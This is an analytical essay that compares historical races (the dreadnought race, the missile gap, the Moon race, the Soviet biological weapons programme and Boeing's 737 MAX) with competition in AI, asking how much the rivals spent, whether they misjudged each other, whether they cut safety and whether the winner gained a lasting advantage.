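Rivals have also raced to build battleships, long-range missiles, Moon rockets and biological weapons, and Boeing's contest with Airbus shows similar pressures in a market. Four questions apply to each case: what share of output or budget the racers spent, whether the rival was as close as they believed, whether they cut back on safety, and whether the winner gained a lasting advantage.

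### The security dilemma and Richardson's equations

In 1978 the political scientist Robert Jervis described the "security dilemma", in which the steps a state takes to protect itself often make other states less secure. If one country builds battleships to guard its trade, its neighbour has to worry about a blockade and may build battleships too, even if neither wants a war. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (Scharre, 2021) applies the idea to military AI. A country that automates its forces to react faster gives its rivals a reason to do the same, and all of them could end up with no advantage and less control over a war.

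Lewis Fry Richardson, a British meteorologist and Quaker, had already turned this kind of reaction into equations. Let x and y be what two countries spend on arms each year. In the simplest version, where both countries respond in the same way:

yearly change in x = ky − ax + g

yearly change in y = kx − ay + g

Here k measures how strongly a country responds to its rival's spending, a measures how strongly the cost of its own arms holds it back, and g is the pressure from grievances and ambitions that don't depend on the rival's arms. If k is smaller than a, spending levels off at g/(a − k). If k is larger, it keeps growing. In this example, g is 10 and both countries start at 50:

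| Year | Stable race (k = 0.2, a = 0.3) | Unstable race (k = 0.3, a = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 5 | 70 | 142 |
| 10 | 83 | 289 |
| 20 | 94 | 909 |

Overestimating a rival's spending can make a stable race unstable. If both countries in the stable race respond to estimates that are more than 50% too high, k is in effect above 0.3, and spending never levels off.

Richardson found that his equations fitted the combined military budgets of France, Russia, Germany and Austria-Hungary, which rose from about £200 million in 1909 to almost £290 million in 1913. But he had only four yearly changes to explain, and later researchers had much less success with American and Soviet budgets. The model is more useful for understanding what makes a race escalate than for predicting spending. For example, an AI developer whose data centres earn money has a lower *a* than a navy, because the burden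 of its existing spending restrains it less.

### The dreadnought race

HMS *Dreadnought*, which Britain completed in 1906, was so much faster and better armed than earlier battleships that it made them obsolete. Britain had the most of those older ships, so it lost much of its lead by building the new one. Germany was already expanding its navy and aimed for two large warships to every three British ones, according to 1914-1918-online's *Naval Race between Germany and Great Britain, 1898-1912* (2015). In 1908 Germany raised its building rate to four large ships a year.

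By 1913 the Royal Navy cost about £49 million a year, roughly 2% of British output and a quarter of central government spending. Germany spent a little under 1% of its output on its navy. For comparison, the four big cloud companies plan to invest roughly 2% of US output in 2026.

The race was most frantic in 1909, when the Admiralty, which ran the British navy, learned that Germany had ordered warships ahead of its published timetable. The Admiralty raised its forecast of German dreadnoughts by the spring of 1912 from 13 to 17 and thought 21 possible, while Britain would have 18. The Conservative leader Arthur Balfour predicted 25 German ones. Germany actually had nine, according to Arming All Sides' *Mulliner & The Big Navy Scare*.

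Many historians have dismissed the scare as gossip or a ploy for a bigger naval budget. Seligmann's *Intelligence Information and the 1909 Naval Scare* shows that the Admiralty had good evidence and believed it. Germany had promised two contracts early, as Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, the head of the German naval office, later admitted. But the Admiralty wrongly assumed that ships ordered early would be finished early. It knew how good Germany's shipyards and gun factories were, but it seems to have known little about the German navy's cumbersome purchasing rules and the late deliveries of armour plate. German yards still needed 36 to 40 months to complete a large warship.

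An AI company could easily make the same mistake about a rival. It might see chip orders and new data centres without knowing about failed training runs or delays in connecting power.

Britain ordered eight dreadnoughts in 1909 instead of four. In 1911 the member of Parliament Robert Harcourt asked why the government had gone ahead with the extra four, which it had originally justified by the possibility that Germany would have 17. Reginald McKenna, the minister in charge of the navy, replied that a full answer would be too long (Hansard, 1911).

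Germany couldn't keep up because raising taxes was politically difficult and critics wanted to put the army first. In Richardson's terms, Germany's *a* was too high. By 1914 Britain had 45 dreadnoughts and battlecruisers built or under construction, against Germany's 26. According to 1914-1918-online, the race was decided almost as soon as it started, yet German naval leaders struggled to admit it. Several attempts at an agreement failed because Britain wanted to keep its superiority cheaply and Tirpitz wouldn't accept limits that helped it do so.

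The naval race added to the hostility between Britain and Germany but didn't cause the decision for war in 1914. Britain's larger fleet let it blockade Germany for the whole war. In 1922, however, Britain accepted naval equality with the United States, which could afford to build more ships.

There is little sign that either navy skimped on safety to build faster. The best-known safety failure came later, at the Battle of Jutland in 1916, when three British battlecruisers blew up and about 3,300 men died. The historian Nicholas Lambert argues that crews had ignored precautions for handling explosives to fire faster. This traded safety for speed, but in combat rather than in shipbuilding.

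### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced a successful test of an intercontinental missile, and in October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Many American politicians came to believe that a "missile gap" would leave the United States dangerously behind. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, encouraged this belief by claiming in 1959 that his country was mass-producing the missiles.

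Parkinson and Potter (2011), in *Closing the Missile Gap*, a history released by the CIA, compare the American estimate of February 1960 with the number of launchers the Soviet Union turned out to have:

| Middle of | Actual launchers | Air Force's estimate | Intelligence agencies' estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| 1961 | 4 | 185 | 140 to 200 |
| 1962 | 38 | 385 | 250 to 350 |
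| 1963 | 91 | 640 | 350 to 450 |

Some evidence had pointed to a slower programme. A panel of experts had expected 30 to 40 Soviet missile tests by the summer of 1959 but counted only 25. The panel decided that the pace was "deliberate", not a crash effort, but still thought the Soviet Union could have 400 to 500 missiles by late 1962. Because the tests continued, analysts assumed that a large deployment would follow, but Soviet leaders had decided to deploy only a few of these huge, awkward missiles and wait for a better model.

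Lowering the estimates was politically risky. When CIA director Allen Dulles presented the 1960 figures to the Senate, Lyndon Johnson wanted to know why the "yardstick" for the threat had changed. The hearing was hostile, and Dulles ordered his staff to step up their work on the question.

New intelligence then led to a much lower estimate of 10 to 25 launchers in September 1961, according to the US State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961). The Air Force still estimated about 50, partly because it thought such an aggressive Soviet foreign policy must have missiles behind it. According to Day's *Of myths and missiles*, satellite photographs from late 1961 finally proved that no large force was hidden in Siberia. The CIA's *What was the Missile Gap?* calls the original estimates "reasonable, although erroneous".

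The United States continued its build-up after the discovery and had deployed 1,000 of its new Minuteman missiles by 1967. It spent about 9% of its output on defence around 1960, though only part of that went on missiles. The build-up gave it a large but brief lead. By 1972, when the two countries agreed to freeze their numbers, the Soviet Union had about 1,600 intercontinental launchers, built or under construction, and the United States had 1,054.

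Soviet haste killed at least 74 people on 24 October 1960, when an R-16, the better model that Soviet leaders were waiting for, exploded on its launch pad. An upper-stage engine had fired by accident while engineers were repairing the fully fuelled missile. The dead included Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, the commander of the Soviet missile forces, who had been sitting close to the rocket. Draining the fuel first would have been much safer, but it would have delayed the test by weeks, and officials wanted a launch before the anniversary of the revolution on 7 November. Skipping the safe procedure saved no time, because the R-16 did not fly until the following February.

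### The Moon race

In April 1961, after the Soviet Union had put the first person in space, President Kennedy asked his advisers for a space project that the United States could win. The rocket engineer Wernher von Braun recommended a Moon landing, which would need a rocket about ten times as powerful as any the Soviet Union had. Both countries would have to develop one, so the Soviet lead would matter less.

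NASA told Congress in 1973 that the Apollo programme had cost $25.4 billion. NASA's budget peaked in 1966 at 4.4% of federal spending and about 0.7% of US output. The Congressional Research Service, which counted Apollo more narrowly, put the programme's peak at 2.2% of federal spending and 0.4% of output, the same share of output as the Manhattan Project.

The Soviet Union was a real rival, but it was further behind in the race to land on the Moon than it looked. It approved a landing programme only in August 1964, more than three years after Kennedy announced his. Its chief designers fought over money and engines, and its Moon rocket, the N1, failed on all four of its launches between 1969 and 1972. It came much closer to sending people around the Moon without landing. In September 1968 a Soviet spacecraft carried tortoises around the Moon and back. NASA sent Apollo 8 to orbit the Moon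 that December partly because it feared a Soviet flight with cosmonauts.

Both countries lost crews in 1967. On 27 January a fire during a launch rehearsal killed the three astronauts of Apollo 1. NASA's review board couldn't identify the exact spark but found that the sealed cabin had contained pressurised pure oxygen, plenty of flammable material and vulnerable wiring. The crew would have needed at least 90 seconds to open the hatch. NASA hadn't classified the rehearsal as hazardous, because the rocket had no fuel.

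Schedule pressure probably contributed, since a NASA review had found serious problems with the contractor's work more than a year earlier. But NASA had used pure oxygen in all its earlier crewed spacecraft without a fire, so overconfidence was also to blame.

Three months later Vladimir Komarov died when the parachute of his spacecraft, Soyuz 1, failed. All three attempts to fly the Soyuz without a crew had gone badly wrong. But the Soviet Union hadn't sent anyone into space for two years, and its leaders wanted a spectacular docking of two spacecraft in time for May Day. The designers were confident despite the failed tests, according to "Rockets and People" by Boris Chertok, one of the programme's senior engineers. Investigators concluded that the parachute had stuck in its container, a fault that another test flight might have revealed.

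NASA stopped flying astronauts for more than 20 months while it rebuilt the Apollo spacecraft, and still landed on the Moon in July 1969. It had time for the repairs partly because the Soviet program was having similar trouble, though NASA didn't know how long it had.

The Moon landing brought the United States enormous prestige but no power over its rival. The Soviet Union turned to space stations. After the United States retired its space shuttles in 2011, it had to buy seats for its astronauts on Russian Soyuz spacecraft until 2020.

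### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The United States dropped out of the biological arms race in November 1969, when President Nixon gave up biological weapons. His advisers considered them of little use to a country with nuclear bombs. In 1972 the United States, the Soviet Union and many other countries signed a treaty that banned the weapons but included no inspections.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and secretly expanded its germ weapons programme, much of it inside a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. Outsiders have no reliable figures for the programme's budget. Estimates of its staff in the late 1980s go as high as about 60,000, or roughly 0.05% of the Soviet workforce.

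The Soviet scientists were racing against a programme that no longer existed. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy director, wrote in "Biohazard" (1999) that he had assumed the Americans were cheating too. He changed his mind only in December 1991, when he visited American sites and found them abandoned or converted to other uses. The former diplomat Raymond Garthoff has claimed that American counter-intelligence had strengthened the Soviet belief in American cheating by passing Moscow false reports of secret weapons work. It is uncertain how much difference the reports made, but if Garthoff is right, the case is a good example of how deceiving a rival can backfire.

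In April 1979 a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, a city of more than a million people, released anthrax spores into the air. Soviet officials blamed the resulting deaths on contaminated meat. Matthew Meselson and colleagues investigated after the Soviet collapse and reported in *Science* in 1994 that they had found records of at least 66 deaths. They also worked out where the victims had been in the week of the release. Most had been in a narrow strip running about four kilometres downwind from the laboratory.

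According to Alibek, who heard it from colleagues, workers removed a clogged filter and the next shift started the machines without replacing it. Secrecy made the accident worse, because the authorities hid the cause from the doctors treating the victims. Secrecy also meant that the city's residents couldn't object to having a dangerous plant there. The accident's link to racing is weaker than its link to secrecy, since a careless shift could forget a filter in a programme with no rival.

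The Soviet Union gained no visible advantage from its germ weapons. It couldn't use them to deter anyone without admitting that it had broken the treaty banning them, and nuclear weapons still protected the United States. Boris Yeltsin, Russia's first president, ordered an end to the programme in 1992.

### Boeing's 737 MAX

In December 2010 Airbus announced the A320neo, a version of its most popular airliner with engines that burned much less fuel. Boeing had been considering an entirely new aircraft to replace its best-seller, the 737. In July 2011 American Airlines, until then a loyal Boeing customer, ordered 260 Airbus jets. Boeing dropped the new design and within weeks offered a 737 with new engines, the 737 MAX.

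Airbus was as real a threat as Boeing believed, and its A320neo reached airlines 16 months before the MAX. But competition led Boeing to choose the cheaper project, and the company's total research budget stayed between about 3% and 5% of revenue from 2012 to 2016. A race for customers can put more pressure on engineers without increasing spending.

The larger engines changed how the aircraft handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time. In October 2018 and March 2019, faulty sensor readings led it to push two aircraft into dives, and 346 people died.

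After an investigation, the US House transportation committee concluded in September 2020 that competition with Airbus had put Boeing's staff under great pressure over costs and deadlines. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if pilots needed simulator training for the MAX. Boeing therefore had a strong reason to play down anything new about the aircraft, and most pilots didn't know that MCAS existed.

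Regulators didn't fully make up for this. After the first crash, the Federal Aviation Administration estimated that the MAX might have about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime if nobody fixed the software. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix.

Investigators had access to internal emails and contracts, so this is the best-documented link between competition and reduced safety among these cases. Competition alone wasn't enough to cause the disaster, since Airbus faced the same market and had no comparable one. Boeing also lost far more than it saved. Regulators grounded the MAX for 20 months, and by January 2020 the company put its costs at more than $18 billion.

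Engineers can also cut tests when they have no rival. Scharre gives the example of the V-22 Osprey, an American military aircraft that takes off like a helicopter. Under schedule pressure, the programme ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow problem. That problem later caused a crash that killed 19 people. The programme's manager said meeting a funding deadline had mattered more than completing the tests.

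### Whether AI competition is an arms race

Scharre argues that military competition in AI isn't an arms race. He uses the political scientist Michael Wallace's definition, in which two countries of similar strength increase their military spending abnormally fast in response to each other. Normal growth is 4% to 5% a year, and in an arms race it exceeds 10%. The Pentagon spent about $5 billion on AI research and development in 2020, only 0.7% of its budget. In a later interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Scharre put AI's share at roughly 1% and described an "adoption competition", in which the armed forces that use AI best gain the advantage. CEPA's *AI and Arms Races* adds that the leading companies seek profit and don't build weapons.

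Spending on data centres has since grown far faster than Wallace's threshold, but most of the money is private and most of the uses are civilian, so Scharre's argument about the term "arms race" still holds. That argument has little bearing on safety, however, and Scharre himself warns of a "race to the bottom" in which armed forces skip tests to deploy AI before their rivals. This forecast depends on whether being late is a serious disadvantage and whether safety work takes time. Both can be true of missiles, AI models or airliners, though Boeing and Airbus weren't in an arms race.

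Calling the competition a race may still make it worse. *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) separates the dangers of an actual race from those of race rhetoric, and warns that the risks include less care over safety and a greater chance of conflict. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that race rhetoric weakens the long-established standards engineers use to decide whether a critical system is safe enough.

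American officials use the race as a reason to accept more risk. Lawfare quotes Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, as saying that "speed wins" and that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment". But officials who already wanted to move fast may find the word "race" useful, so quotations like this can't show that it changed anyone's decision.

An American crash programme might also persuade China's leaders to seek a decisive advantage in AI. Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, found in 2025 that they wanted to lead in AI but hadn't clearly committed to seeking such an advantage. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* makes a similar argument and cites Amodei's 2017 warning that a race between the United States and China could create "the perfect storm for safety catastrophes".

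Some warnings about rivals come from people who would profit from a race. H. H. Mulliner, one of the Admiralty's informants before 1909, managed a British arms factory. A naval officer who read his report on German gun production asked for confirmation from "an unprejudiced source". Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how technology companies have promoted the idea of a race with China in advertisements, white papers and congressional hearings. Mulliner was right about the German factories, so a financial interest is a reason to check a claim rather than dismiss it.

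Avoiding the word "race" also has risks, because a government that assumes there is no race can be wrong. The United States had stopped making biological weapons and for years didn't know how large the Soviet programme was.

### Races that ended early or never began

People remember races that escalated, so a list of famous ones exaggerates how often rivals race to the end.

In the 1960s the United States, the Soviet Union and an Anglo-French partnership were each developing a supersonic airliner. Congress stopped funding the American one in 1971 because of its cost, noise and possible damage to the atmosphere. The Soviet Tu-144 flew first, but one crashed at the Paris air show in 1973, killing 14 people, and the model carried passengers for only about seven months. Airlines flew only 14 of the Anglo-French Concordes. The United States almost certainly saved money by dropping out.

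In 1974 leading biologists asked colleagues around the world to voluntarily postpone certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. The pause lasted until February 1975, when participants at a conference in Asilomar, California, agreed on safety rules. It worked even though the scientists were competing for discoveries. But it was short, and few of them expected a rival to gain much from a few months' head start.

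The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 stopped a new battleship race between the United States, Britain and Japan by limiting their fleets to a ratio of 5:5:3. It held until Japan left at the end of 1936. Battleships were easy to count, but the Soviet Union hid germ laboratories for decades. An AI agreement would probably be easier to check if it limited large data centres rather than algorithms.

In each of these cases, the side that held back didn't think it was giving up a decisive advantage. Supersonic airliners looked unprofitable, and a nuclear power didn't need germ weapons. These cases show that rivals can stop when the prize looks modest, but they are much weaker evidence that rivals would stop when leaders think the prize could decide who dominates the world.

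Political scientists have also studied large numbers of arms races, mostly to find out whether they lead to war. Wallace's 1979 study covered 99 serious disputes between major powers from 1816 to 1965. War followed 23 of the 28 disputes that came with an arms race, but only three of the other 71. Paul Diehl objected in 1983 that Wallace had counted the world wars separately for each pair of countries. Using different methods, he found that only three of 12 disputes with a build-up on both sides led to war, and that ten of the 13 wars in his data had no such build-up.

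Samuel Huntington's essay "Arms Races: Prerequisites and Results" (1958) compared 13 arms races since 1840. He thought long races usually ended peacefully, and that races to invent better weapons were less likely to cause war than races to build more of the same ones. An AI race would be mainly about invention. But Huntington was writing about weapons that took years to develop, which gave both sides time to adjust, and his essay counted wars, not accidents or skipped tests.

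### The five cases compared

Competitors overestimated their rivals in most of these cases, and the errors were largest where the rival was most secretive. The evidence that competition itself reduced safety is strongest for the R-16, Soyuz 1 and the 737 MAX, where people facing a deadline went ahead despite warnings or skipped a known precaution.

| Case | Share spent | Was the rival as close as believed? | Was safety cut? | Did the winner gain a lasting advantage? |
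|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dreadnoughts | Navy about 2% of British output and a little under 1% of German output in 1913 | No: Germany had 9 in spring 1912, and Britain feared 17 to 21 | Little sign of it in shipbuilding | Over Germany, yes, but Britain accepted equality with the United States in 1922 |
| Missiles | All US defence about 9% of output around 1960 | No: 4 Soviet launchers in mid-1961, against an estimate of 140–200 | Yes, in the R-16 explosion | No: the Soviet Union had more launchers by 1972 |
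| Moon landing | NASA 4.4% of federal spending and about 0.7% of output in 1966 | Partly: close to a flight around the Moon, far from a landing | Yes for Soyuz 1, probably for Apollo 1 | Prestige, but no power over the loser |
| Soviet biological weapons | Budget unknown, perhaps 0.05% of the workforce | No: the American programme had ended | Yes, but secrecy and carelessness explain it better than haste | No |
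| 737 MAX | All Boeing research 3–5% of revenue | Yes | Yes, according to the House committee | Boeing lost money and customers to Airbus |
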